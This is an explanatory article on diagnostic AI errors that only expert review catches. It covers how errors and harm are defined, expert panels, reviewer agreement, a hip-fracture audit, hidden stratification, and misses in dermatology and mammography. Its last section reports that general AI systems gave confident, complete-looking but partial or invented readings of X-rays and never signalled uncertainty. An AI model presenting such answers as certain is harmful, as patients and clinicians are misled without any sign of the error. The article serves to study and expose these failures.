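# Errors of diagnostic AI that are hard to recognise without expert physician review

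## What a diagnostic AI error is and how physicians judge one

Diagnostic AI is software that names, ranks or rules out possible diseases, reads medical images, or advises on tests, urgency and treatment. Some of these programs do one narrow job, such as marking fractures on X-rays. Others are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text, answer questions in prose and often accept images. Doctors use both kinds as decision support, meaning the software advises and the clinician decides. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% of American physicians use LLMs. Patients also consult LLMs directly. Some diagnostic errors are obvious to anyone who reads the output, but others look like competent advice, and physicians find them only by checking the output against the patient, the scan or the record.

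In an invented case, a 74-year-old man tells a chatbot that he has had pain in his left side and lower back for three hours, that he nearly fainted at breakfast but feels better now, and that a home urine strip shows blood. The chatbot replies that this sounds like a kidney stone. It explains that most small stones pass on their own, suggests fluids and a painkiller, and tells him to see a doctor if he develops a fever or the pain lasts more than two days. This is reasonable advice about kidney stones, but the reply never mentions a ruptured abdominal aortic aneurysm, a tear in a widened stretch of the body's main artery, which often kills even patients who reach surgery.

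His symptoms fit both conditions. According to the review *Abdominal emergencies in the geriatric patient*, a leaking aneurysm can irritate the tube between kidney and bladder and cause blood in the urine. Low blood pressure can also recover for a while if the leak seals itself. Doctors make this mistake too. Bergmark, Sadeghi and colleagues (2024), in *Initial signs in patients with ruptured abdominal aortic aneurysms*, cite studies in which emergency departments initially misdiagnosed 30–40% of ruptures, with kidney stones among the most common misdiagnoses. Of their own 216 patients in Stockholm, only 13% had the textbook triad of abdominal pain, fainting and a pulsating mass. A careful emergency physician would still include the aneurysm in the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, including unlikely but dangerous ones. The man at home doesn't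 know which conditions belong on that list, so he cannot notice that one is missing.

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that fluent, confident prose gives readers no sign of an error, and that a person whom a chatbot wrongly reassures may never connect a later diagnosis with that conversation. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, by Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), four physicians graded 150 LLM answers to real patients' questions. In three experiments, 300 lay participants then judged a selection of these answers alongside answers by doctors. They rated the LLM answers that the physicians had graded low about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers. The physicians graded 44% of the LLM answers low, but the model is now several generations old, so that figure is a poor guide to current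 systems. The lay readers' difficulty is less dependent on the model's age, because a better model does not teach its users how to recognise a poor answer.

### Errors, harm and accuracy figures

The chatbot's reply is an error of omission, meaning it leaves out a diagnosis, test, warning or treatment that the patient needed. An error of commission states or recommends something wrong or harmful, such as a drug that would worsen the bleeding. Physicians often cover both kinds in a rubric, a list of criteria that add or deduct points from an answer's score. In HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health questions with physician-written rubrics, one criterion gives 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and another deducts 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed dose. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues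 (2026) had an LLM grade the AI summaries above Google's search results against these rubrics. The summaries earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% of those for completeness. Where a rubric named a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the summaries contained it.

An error does not always harm the patient. If the man stays at home and bleeds, the harm is actual, and patient-safety staff call it an adverse event. If his daughter distrusts the chatbot and calls an ambulance, the bad advice has reached him without injuring him, which Health.mil's *Patient Safety Event (PS Event)* (2023), a US military health definition, calls a no-harm event. If a nurse reads the reply and stops it before it is sent, that is a near miss. PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a primer from a US government patient-safety site, uses "near miss" more broadly, for any error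 that did not harm the patient because of luck or early detection. In most evaluations of AI, no patient has followed the advice, so the physicians judge potential harm, meaning what could have happened if someone had acted on the output unchanged.

*Two decades of diagnostic safety research* (Khan, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists five widely used definitions of diagnostic error. One of the older ones judges a diagnosis by what more definitive information later showed. Another counts only missed opportunities, given the evidence available at the time. If the man had typed only "my back hurts", the missed aneurysm would be an error under the first definition, but under the second, reviewers would have to decide whether the chatbot should have asked his age and whether he had felt faint.

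The measures are firmer for software that answers yes or no. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the software flags, and each one it misses is a false negative. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. If 20 of 1,000 X-rays show a fracture, a program that flags 18 of those 20 and 49 of the other 980 has a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 95% and two false negatives. Its overall accuracy is 94.9%, but a program that never flagged anything would reach 98% while missing all 20 fractures. For this reason, *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a systematic review, recommends reporting the full cross-table of results rather than a single figure.

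Many image classifiers produce a score, and the user picks the cutoff above which a scan counts as positive. The AUC, or area under the curve, summarises performance over all possible cutoffs. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen scan with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen scan without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A high AUC means the program ranks scans well on average, but it does not show which patients the program misses at the cutoff a hospital uses.

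### What counts as the right answer

All these figures depend on a reference standard, the answer that a study treats as correct. A laboratory result settles only a narrow question, since a child who tests positive for adenovirus may also have a bacterial infection. In *BV score differentiates viral from bacterial-viral co-infection in adenovirus PCR positive children*, two or three paediatricians therefore classified each child from the whole file, with "indeterminate" as an option. Doctors also tend to order the decisive test only when they already suspect the disease. In *AI on AI*, the neurologist Rastall gives the example of a patient whose stroke is mistaken for an inner-ear problem. The patient often goes home without an MRI scan, and the record then looks the same as that of a patient who did have an inner-ear problem.

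The later course of the illness can expose such a miss if the patient returns to the same hospital and somebody connects the two visits. Patients who go elsewhere or die at home are lost to follow-up. Later events can also be misleading, because treatment may cure a disease that nobody diagnosed, and a new illness may begin after the consultation.

The remaining option is the verdict of a panel of experts. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, reviewed 81 studies that used one. Among those that gave the size of the panel, 46% used two members and 29% used three, which the reviewers thought too few for cases that are hard by definition. Only 36% of the studies explained how the panel handled disagreements. The reviewers also warn of incorporation bias, in which experts who see the output of the test under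 study may rely on it and make the test look better than it is. But hiding the output can deprive the panel of useful information, so the reviewers suggest that the panel decide first without it and then again with it.

A second panel may also decide differently. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a new group of experts re-scored AI diagnoses from 30 cases and agreed only weakly with the original panels, with correlations and kappas from 0.11 to 0.41. Discussion can bring experts into agreement without necessarily adding to what they know. In *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies*, three experts discussed 11 patients with suspected brain disease, and their consensus rose from 52% to 94% while their average confidence stayed at 85%.

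### How a panel review works

Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) illustrate the whole procedure for judging a diagnostic error in *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, a Swiss study of ordinary hospital care without AI. Reviewers of AI outputs follow much the same steps.

Physicians begin by drawing a random sample, because complaints and incident reports contain only errors that somebody noticed. Marx and colleagues put 3,557 eligible admissions in random order and read until they had found 50 patients with a diagnostic error, which took 347 records. A random sample can still miss rare errors. If one output in 500 contains a fatal omission, a sample of 300 has a 55% chance of including none.

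The two reviewers, both experienced internists, trained by using their questionnaire on five cases discussed at hospital meetings about bad outcomes. According to the study, nobody formally tested whether this training was adequate.

Each reviewer then rates every case alone. The Swiss pair read the records in chronological order to limit hindsight bias, the influence of already knowing the outcome. They scored 13 statements from 1 to 7, and the last determined the verdict: 5 or more meant an error, 3 or 4 meant unsure, and 2 or less meant no error. Hiding the source of AI answers also helps, since the experts in Shekar and colleagues' study rated these answers higher when they did not know the source. Even careful reviewers see only what is in the record, and in the Nigerian clinics described later, chart reviewers and the physicians who examined the patients disagreed.

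Marx and colleagues settled their 48 disputed cases by adjudication with senior internists, and the group classed 32 as errors and 16 as sound. The two reviewers had independently flagged only 18 of the same errors, so they had initially disagreed on most of the errors in the final count. Some studies drop the cases that stay unresolved. For *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), experts on myeloma, a blood cancer, agreed at once on 326 of 500 items, settled 143 more by adjudication and excluded 31, nearly all because both experts had abstained. Such exclusions mean that an AI system is not tested on the questions the experts could not resolve.

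Last, the reviewers grade severity. Marx and colleagues used four levels, from none to major. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used the World Health Organization's five: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. Wu and colleagues combined harm and appropriateness in one scale from 1 to 9. Three physicians, each blind to the others' scores, used it to rate every action a doctor might plausibly take in a case. Leaving out an action rated 7 to 9 counted as a harm of omission, and recommending one rated 1 to 3 counted as a harm of commission. Ratings at the ends of the scale marked severe harm, but an error stayed in that grade only if all three physicians agreed on it; otherwise it dropped one level.

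### Measuring agreement between reviewers

Even highly trained reviewers usually agree only moderately on whether care harmed a patient, according to PSNet, a problem that returns with the AI adviser in Kenyan clinics. Percentages can hide this when errors are rare. Suppose two physicians each read the same 100 outputs, each flags 10 as dangerous, and 5 of the flags coincide. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 that neither flagged, so raw agreement is 90%. But two people who flagged 10 outputs each at random would both flag an output 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both pass it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), which makes 82% agreement by chance alone. Kappa measures how much of the remaining room the reviewers fill:

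kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The Swiss reviewers had 86.2% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.43.

Some statisticians find kappa too harsh when one verdict dominates, and prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. AC1 is 0.88 for the invented pair and was 0.84 for the Swiss pair. A wide gap between the two measures shows that the rarity of one verdict is lowering kappa. When both are low, the reviewers really disagree. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), for example, two independent clinicians rated 50 items with a kappa of 0.47 and an AC1 of 0.50. On a graded scale, reviewers may also differ by only one grade. In *IatroBench* (2026), two physicians scored the harm of AI omissions on a five-point scale. They gave the same score 69% of the time, with a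 kappa of 0.33, but their scores were within one point of each other 98% of the time.

A high AC1 offers little reassurance about rare dangerous errors, though, because it mostly reflects agreement on the easy cases. In the invented example, the two reviewers flagged 15 outputs between them and agreed on a third of those.

### What several reviewers add

Because physicians disagree in this way, reviews use more than one, and the rule for combining their verdicts matters as much as the number of physicians. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 outputs, 50 contain a dangerous error. Each reviewer catches 60% of these errors and wrongly flags 10% of the 950 sound outputs.

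| An output counts as flagged if | Dangerous errors caught (of 50) | Sound outputs flagged (of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| a single reviewer flags it | 30 | 95 |
| any of three reviewers flags it | about 47 | about 257 |
| at least two of three flag it | about 32 | about 27 |

All three reviewers miss a given error with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, so accepting a flag from any of the three misses only about 3 of the 50 errors. However, it also leaves adjudicators to sort some 300 flagged outputs, most of them sound. A majority vote removes the false alarms but finds hardly more errors than one physician working alone. Requiring unanimity would catch only about 11 of the 50. Wu and colleagues' unanimity rule lowers an error's grade instead of discarding it, but it reduces their count of severe errors for the same reason.

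The table assumes that reviewers err independently, but physicians who trained in the same way often do not. Suppose that nobody on the panel would recognise 15 of the 50 errors, and that each reviewer catches six in seven of the rest. Each reviewer still catches 30 of the 50, but under "any of three" the panel now finds 35 instead of 47. Any two reviewers also agree on 83% of the dangerous outputs, up from 52%, which makes the panel look more reliable even though it misses more errors. *Framing diagnostic error* describes how, in ordinary medicine, agreement among several clinicians can obscure a wrong diagnosis until someone complains or looks back at the case. Adding reviewers with the same background would not help. Mixing specialties and hospitals on the panel has a better chance of revealing the missed errors, as does checking some verdicts against what later happened to the patients.

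## A hip-fracture detector and the misses its average accuracy hid

Hip fractures have a firmer reference standard than most conditions because a surgeon who repairs the bone sees the break. In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) drew on surgical records to test a program for detecting fractures near the top of the thigh bone on X-rays. They had trained it on 45,786 images of single hips from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia, 4,861 of which showed a fracture. Such a program could help doctors because the diagnosis remains uncertain after the first X-ray in up to 10% of patients with a suspected hip fracture, and emergency departments often begin treatment before a radiologist has written a report.

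For the main test, the team randomly picked 200 fractured and 200 intact hips from emergency patients whose images the program had never processed. They established the right answers from X-ray reports, later scans, surgical records and at least six months of follow-up. The program reached an AUC of 0.994, against 0.969 for five radiologists working on diagnostic-quality screens. At the chosen cutoff, it missed nine of the 200 fractures (95.5% sensitivity) and raised one false alarm (99.5% specificity), and no doctor in the study beat it on either measure. But the test put the radiologists at a slight disadvantage, because they knew nothing about the patients and the team counted the answer "likely fracture, needs further imaging" as a failure to find the fracture. Counting that answer as a positive raised their AUC to 0.985.

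The team then tried the program on 81 hip X-rays from Stanford University Medical Center in California. The AUC was still 0.980, meaning the program still generally ranked broken hips above intact ones. But at the same cutoff it now missed 10 of 40 fractures, so its sensitivity had dropped to 75%. To get sensitivity back above 95%, the team had to lower the cutoff from 0.62 to 0.0001, which caused more false alarms. They judged that the program would be clinically unusable at the new site with the original cutoff.

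### What a radiologist found among the errors

The team first split the 400 Adelaide images by age, sex and type of fracture, and saw nothing alarming. The program did slightly worse in patients over 80, but so did the radiologists. On nine subtle fractures, its AUC was 0.964, compared with 0.982 for the radiologists.

A radiologist then reviewed all ten images the program had misread and noticed that abnormal bones were unusually common among them. The team went back to the full set and found six hips with severe deformities or Paget's disease, which makes bone thick and misshapen. The program had misread three of those six, an error rate of 50%, compared with 2.5% overall. If it had misread all six, the overall error rate would have risen only to 3.25%.

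The program also missed a fracture in which the broken pieces of bone had clearly shifted out of place, a kind doctors consider simple to recognise. Among other things, doctors check whether a smooth curve called Shenton's line runs unbroken along the pelvis and the inner edge of the thigh bone's neck. The team made heat maps of the image regions that most influenced the program's output. These often highlighted part of that curve but almost never the outer edge of the bone, even where it was plainly broken. In the missed case, the outer edge was disrupted, but the displaced pieces formed a plausible curve on the inside. This may be why the program classified the hip as intact, though the team cautioned that a single error is weak evidence and that such heat maps have known failings.

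The missed fractures are well established, since they don't depend on the radiologist's opinion. The 50% error rate is much less certain. Three errors in six cases are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%, and the team singled out this group because it had already seen errors there. A single radiologist, who was also one of the study's authors, carried out the audit, so there is no inter-rater agreement to report. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that such findings may not be statistically reliable, and say the purpose is to discover possible dangers before clinical use.

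### How an algorithmic audit works

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out the method behind this review. Auditors begin by writing down what the program is for, who will use it and what could go wrong. They rank each risk by how severe its consequences would be and how often it is likely to occur. They can also score how easily staff would detect the failure before it did harm. The hip audit left that score out because most of the failures would be hard to detect in the normal workflow and so would have received similar scores.

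The auditors next collect false positives and false negatives from earlier tests or from incidents during use. Identifying these errors requires knowing the right answer, which hospitals often do not record once a program is in service. Liu and colleagues also count a correct output as an error if the program reached it in a way that will fail elsewhere. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that responds to the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious moles.

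A clinician then compares the errors with cases the program got right, looking for features the errors share, and notes any single error that would surprise a doctor. Heat maps and similar tools can suggest explanations at this stage.

Auditors then have to test each suspected group separately, which is usually laborious because nobody has labelled the images by the feature that defines the group. To calculate an error rate, they have to find the group's correctly read cases as well as its errors. They test groups defined by patient characteristics such as age, clinical types that experts listed in advance, and any groups they noticed among the errors. Because the groups are small and numerous, some will look bad by chance, so Liu and colleagues advise confirming each finding in a larger sample. Auditors can also deliberately alter the input. Liu and colleagues cite researchers who showed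 that shoulder position, or the letter marking left or right on the film, could mislead a COVID-19 detector for chest X-rays.

The audit ends with conditions of use. Developers can retrain the program or move its cutoff, and a hospital can require a doctor to check certain cases, exclude some patients or stop using the program. The hospital can also set a minimum performance in advance and switch the program off if it falls below that level. For the hip detector, Liu and colleagues suggest excluding patients with deformed thigh bones if further monitoring confirms the problem. But this exclusion works only if somebody recognises the deformity before the program reads the image, and it may leave those patients with worse care than everyone else.

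### Hidden stratification and the chest drain

The abnormal hips are a case of hidden stratification. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term for unrecognised subgroups within a single label. "Lung cancer", for instance, covers solid and partly solid tumours, in the centre of the lung or at its edge. A program may do badly on a rare form and still do well on average, because the average mostly reflects the common forms. Serious forms of disease are often the rarer ones, so the average may hide failures on the patients in most danger.

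The clearest example is pneumothorax, a lung that has collapsed because air has leaked into the space around it. Doctors treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain to let the air out. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a classifier trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain, although 80% of those in the test images did. The classifier's AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.87 overall, 0.94 when a drain was present and 0.77 when it was not. It had apparently learned to use the tube as a sign of the disease. It works much less well for untreated patients, whose collapsed lung can kill them, than for patients already diagnosed and treated, who are usually out of danger.

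The more dangerous of two programs can even have the better average accuracy. Suppose each reads 1,000 X-rays of collapsed lungs, 800 with a chest drain and 200 without.

| | Found, drain in place (of 800) | Found, no drain (of 200) | Found overall (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 760 (95%) | 120 (60%) | 880 (88%) |
| Program B | 680 (85%) | 170 (85%) | 850 (85%) |

Program A has the higher overall sensitivity, but it misses 80 untreated patients, while program B misses 30. In an emergency department where nobody has a drain yet, program A would find 60% of collapsed lungs, not 88%.

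The 2019 paper compares three ways of finding such subgroups. In the first, experts list the subtypes in advance and label the test images accordingly. An earlier test of the Adelaide hip detector on 643 fractures used this method and found a sensitivity of 98.1% overall but 90.0% for subtle fractures. The method cannot reveal a subtype that the experts did not think of. Reading through the errors can reveal one, as it did with the drains, if the reader spots the pattern.

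Researchers can also have a computer cluster the images, using the numbers that the classifier computes internally, and look for clusters with many errors. On the chest X-rays, 17% of the collapsed lungs in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, so a person comparing the two would probably have noticed the difference. The same technique did not separate the subgroups in a collection of bone X-rays. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that clustering can miss errors because training makes a network disregard irrelevant variation, such as differences in how a machine took the picture. The network's internal numbers may therefore not separate the images that such differences cause it to misread. Sorting by recorded attributes does not help either if nobody recorded the relevant one.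 *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the failures that matter to patients do not always follow the categories that developers have on file.

### Skin lesions that classifiers and dermatologists both misread

Any doctor who looked at the X-ray would probably have seen the displaced hip fracture. Liu and colleagues expect software and doctors to make different errors even when their accuracy is equal. Most human errors in reading scans are failures of perception, for example when a reader finds one abnormality and stops searching, whereas software always processes the whole image. If the errors differ, a doctor who checks the software has a good chance of catching its mistakes, but doctors and software misread some of the same images.

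Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, studied such images among dermatoscopic photographs, which are magnified photographs of skin lesions. They trained five kinds of neural network on different parts of a public collection so that they could test every photograph on networks not trained on it. All the networks misclassified the same 823 images. If the errors had been random, the expected number would have been between 0 and 3.

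Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then diagnosed 190 of these difficult images and 80 control images that every network had classified correctly, without seeing the labels. The most experienced dermatologist gave an additional verdict to avoid ties. Where the panel reached a usable majority, its diagnosis matched the label for 66.2% of the control images (49 of 74) and 29.6% of the difficult ones (45 of 152). The kappa between panel and label was 0.61 on the control images and 0.08, hardly better than chance, on the difficult ones. The dermatologists also agreed less with one another on the difficult images, with a kappa of 0.28 compared with 0.46 on the control images. The panel reached a majority verdict on 58 melanomas among the difficult images and called 18 of them ordinary moles.

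These numbers are meaningful only if the labels are correct. Cino and colleagues could trace the origin of the label for only 254 of the difficult images, and microscopic examination of tissue had confirmed 245 of those. For the rest, they rely on the high rates of tissue confirmation reported for the other collections. Most of the panel's errors are therefore probably real, but the paper does not confirm this for each image. Poor photographs explain some of the errors, since the dermatologists complained that 18 of the 270 images were blurred or otherwise inadequate. The dermatologists also could not examine or touch the skin, and doing so improves diagnosis in practice.

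This panel comes close to the one imagined in the previous section, whose members all fail to recognise the same errors. If a classifier calls one of those 18 melanomas a mole, most experienced dermatologists looking at the same photograph will approve the answer. Only a biopsy or the tumour's later growth would reveal the mistake.

### Breast cancers that mammography AI missed

Hospitals already use AI to read mammograms, and radiologists have begun to examine the cancers it misses. Yee's *Particular breast cancer features contribute to AI-mammography misses* describes one of the larger reviews, which Woo and colleagues in South Korea published in 2025. They ran a commercial program, Lunit Insight MMG, on the mammograms of 1,082 women with 1,097 invasive breast cancers. It failed to mark the right location for 154 cancers (14%). Three radiologists, who did not know which cancers the program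 had missed, judged whether each was suspicious enough to act on. They would have acted on 95 of the 154 missed cancers (61.7%).

In one case, a 42-year-old woman without symptoms had a mammogram that showed a mass with spiky edges, a typical sign of cancer. All three radiologists found it suspicious, but the program had given it a low score and left it unmarked. Surgery confirmed an invasive tumour 1.1 cm across.

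Radiologists who knew about the misses then attributed 56 of them to dense breast tissue, 22 to a position outside the main glandular area, 12 to subtle distortions of the tissue and 5 to faint specks of calcium. Dense tissue had also obscured this woman's tumour. According to Breast360's *Study Identifies Factors that Lead to AI-missed Breast Cancers* (2025), the cancers outside the main glandular area were mostly in the fat behind the gland and in the area beneath the nipple. AuntMinnie's *AI-CAD could improve breast cancer detection* (2025) reports another handicap from a different study, in which software missed 10.1% of cancers. Unlike radiologists, that software did not compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones.

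The blinded review makes the Korean result more credible. But every woman in the sample had cancer, so the radiologists did not have to pick out 95 tumours from thousands of normal mammograms, and the study probably overstates what they would catch in everyday screening. Song, one of the researchers, says in RSNA's *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?* that radiologists had also missed about a third of the cancers the program missed. The women were all Asian and over 70% had dense breasts, as Radiology Business' *Common features of breast cancers missed by AI* notes, so the 14% may not apply to other populations.

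Radiologists do not always recognise such misses. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (2025), van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues showed 14 radiologists 15 cancers that the same company's program had missed and at least one earlier reader had flagged. The radiologists called the lesion very likely malignant in only 19.5% of the readings, and their agreement with one another was poor to fair. The tumours had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for 11 cancers that the program had flagged and human readers had missed.

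These reviews ran the software on old mammograms. Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, audited a program called Transpara in daily use at Johns Hopkins, where a single radiologist reads each mammogram with the program's advice. They found 205 confirmed cancers among 24,427 screenings. The program had rated 188 of those 205 mammograms as intermediate or elevated risk, a sensitivity of about 92%. It also marks suspicious spots, but it had marked the actual cancer in only 175 of the 188. The 92% figure counts the other 13 cancers as detected, although the program pointed to a different part of the breast.

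In 18 of the 205 cases, the radiologist had read the mammogram as normal and the cancer was diagnosed within a year. The program had marked only three of these cancers. It had rated eight of the mammograms low risk and marked the wrong place on the other seven. Eight of the cancers were found as lumps, nine on MRI scans of women at high risk, and one by chance on a chest scan. The auditors worked from the hospital's records, so cancers diagnosed elsewhere may be missing from the count.

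Ambinder and colleagues also tested women with previous breast surgery or a metal clip from a biopsy, whom earlier validation studies had often left out. They accounted for a fifth of the screenings. Among women without cancer, the program rated about 6% of those with surgery or clips as elevated risk, compared with 2.7% of the others. Its sensitivity looked unchanged at about 90%, but the subgroup included only 41 cancers, too few to rule out a substantial drop.

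Software and radiologists often miss the same cancers in other studies too. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), AI read each mammogram before a radiologist did, and it also missed 32 of the 45 cancers that the radiologists missed. Some of these tumours may not have been visible. For *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026), radiologists re-examined the earlier images of 46 cancers that had appeared between screenings. An AI model had scored 19 of the 46 as low risk, and the radiologists could find no sign of cancer in 12 of those 19.

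## Seven AI systems that misread the same patients' scans

Hip-fracture and mammography programs look for one kind of abnormality and return a score. A general AI model accepts almost any scan with a question in ordinary language, and replies with a diagnosis and often a treatment plan. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven such systems 32 cases from real patients, most of them orthopaedic. They used the public versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft Copilot, DeepSeek, Sarvam and Perplexity at the highest reasoning setting available, because these are what patients and junior doctors use. Each system received the written case and the images in a new conversation and answered once, for a total of 224 attempts.

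### How the team chose and graded the cases

Each case had to contain something that experienced clinicians expected to mislead a system that matches familiar patterns. Examples are a second fracture that is easy to miss, a history that contradicts the scan, and a condition that seems to call for surgery but doesn't. Most cases included X-rays, and one had no image. The correct answer came from the imaging reports, the findings during surgery, the implant actually in place and the treatment that resolved the problem. This standard is firm for whether a bone was broken but less firm for treatment, because one plan's success does not prove that another would have failed.

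Twenty-one cases were open questions and eleven were multiple choice. Six patients appeared in both formats, so the 32 cases cover only 26 clinical situations.

Anurag Sharma, an orthopaedic surgeon, selected the cases, wrote the questions and graded the answers. An open answer passed if acting on it as written would have been acceptable care for that patient. A multiple-choice answer passed only if the system picked the right option and had also read the scan correctly and reasoned soundly. Sharma also rated the open answers from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Accuracy had a weight of 0.40, clinical reasoning 0.30, and thoroughness and clinical relevance 0.15 each. An answer rated 3, 4, 3 and 4 on these criteria, in that order, therefore scores

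0.40 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.15 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 = 3.45

Nineteen other physicians then checked every case and every grade against the saved conversations, and settled disagreements by discussion and majority view.

### What the systems got wrong

Only 47 of the 224 attempts passed (21%, 95% confidence interval 16% to 27%). Copilot and Sarvam did best, passing 8 of 32 cases each, while ChatGPT and DeepSeek passed 5 each, a difference that could be due to chance. The open answers averaged 2.44 out of 5. Four of Perplexity's attempts broke down for technical reasons and count as failures. Excluding them raises the overall pass rate only to 21.4%.

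All seven systems failed eleven of the cases, and there was only one case that they all passed. They often made the same mistake. On one hip X-ray, every system missed a hidden second fracture. On nine of the eleven multiple-choice questions, most of the systems chose the same wrong option. The case without an image described an alarming but harmless symptom and included its explanation, yet six systems recommended the same tests for serious disease.

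In one multiple-choice case, the team paired an X-ray with a history written to conflict with it. All seven systems chose the right option, but three had misread the image, either because they followed the false history or because they stopped analysing the film independently. A physician who saw only the chosen options would have approved all seven answers. Most medical benchmarks also grade only the chosen option. Gu (2025) stress-tested six leading models on six widely used benchmarks and found that models with high scores can still be brittle and rely on shortcuts.

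### Two fractures and a painful knee replacement

Sharma and colleagues published four of the cases and kept the other 28 private so that developers cannot train on them. In one published case, the systems had to diagnose a 25-year-old man who had been in a road accident two days earlier. His X-ray showed a broken thigh bone and a broken kneecap. Only Gemini and ChatGPT found both. A third system found the thigh fracture but missed the kneecap; judging by the scores, this was Claude. Copilot, DeepSeek and Sarvam did not reach a correct diagnosis at all. Treatment based on the third system's answer would have left the broken kneecap unrepaired.

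| System | Two fractures | Painful knee replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.55, pass | 1.00, fail |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 3.45, pass | 2.75, fail |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.60, fail | 1.00, fail |
| Microsoft Copilot | 1.00, fail | 2.00, fail |
| DeepSeek Vision | 1.00, fail | 2.00, fail |
| Sarvam 105B | 1.00, fail | 1.00, fail |
| Perplexity Sonar 2 | image failed to upload | 1.00, fail |

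The other patient was a 73-year-old woman whose knee was painful and swollen after a fall at home. She had received an artificial knee three years earlier and had walked without difficulty since. The team asked for the definitive diagnosis and the best treatment, and all seven systems failed. Most diagnosed a fracture next to the implant, but some placed it in the thigh bone and others in the shin bone, based on the same single X-ray. Two recommended replacing the artificial knee, an operation described in the grading notes as "not at all needed". ChatGPT had given a different diagnosis when the team tried the case earlier.

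Each answer names a bone and proposes a treatment, so the woman would have noticed a problem only if she had asked several systems. Even then, she would not have known what was wrong with her knee. Sharma and colleagues don't state the correct diagnosis. Their list of failures includes the case both under wrong diagnosis and under wrong treatment of a correct or partly correct diagnosis, so some answers may have been closer to correct than the uniform "fail" suggests.

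### The five families of failure

The team identified 18 recurring failures from its notes on failing answers and sorted them into five groups. It considers image analysis failures the hardest to fix. Systems missed hairline fractures, described injuries that the film did not show and failed to identify implants. In one case after surgery, some systems reported a fracture and a repair that had never existed, but missed the metal that was in the patient. When an AI model presents invented content as fact, the error is called hallucination.

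The systems also made errors in diagnosis and treatment, and tended to recommend more than the patient needed. A 33-year-old man with a broken pelvis needed surgery only from the front, but five of the seven systems chose surgery from both front and back. Other plans repeated a guideline without naming the implant or procedure the patient needed. When a child had a deformity on both sides, no system graded the two sides separately.

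The third family of errors involves the patient's history. Some systems followed a false history over a correct X-ray, and others recommended a search for serious disease when the text already explained the symptom. A patient who describes an accident inaccurately can therefore cause a system to misread a good scan.

The remaining two families of error are inconsistent answers and sensitivity to question format, and the study cannot fully separate them. Six patients appeared in both formats, giving 42 pairs of verdicts, and in 16 of those pairs a system passed one version and failed the other. On a neck problem, all seven systems passed the open question but only one passed the multiple-choice version. The graders suggest, plausibly, that an open answer can pass by mentioning every reasonable option, while multiple choice forces the system to pick one. But each system answered each version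 only once, and the team saw answers change from one day to the next. Asking the same open question twice might therefore also have produced some reversals, but the team did not measure how many.

### Why a partial reading looks complete

Sharma and colleagues judged partial readings to be the most dangerous image errors. In these, a system confidently reported one abnormality and didn't mention the others. An answer might correctly describe a broken thigh bone, recommend an operation and list the follow-up, but leave out an injury to the kneecap. It would still seem complete, because it has all the parts a reader expects in a report. Someone who cannot read X-rays can only check whether the text is consistent, and would find no problem. A doctor who opens the image will find the fracture where the answer puts it, and may take that as confirmation of the whole report.

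The systems' answers also gave no warning of their errors. According to the team, no system said it was unsure, asked for better images or declined to answer in any case it went on to fail. DeepSeek came closest when it wrote that the pelvis patient's CT scan had not been uploaded, although the team had supplied it, but it still chose an operation. ChatGPT had the lowest average accuracy rating, 2.05, but its ratings for reasoning and relevance were in the middle of the group.

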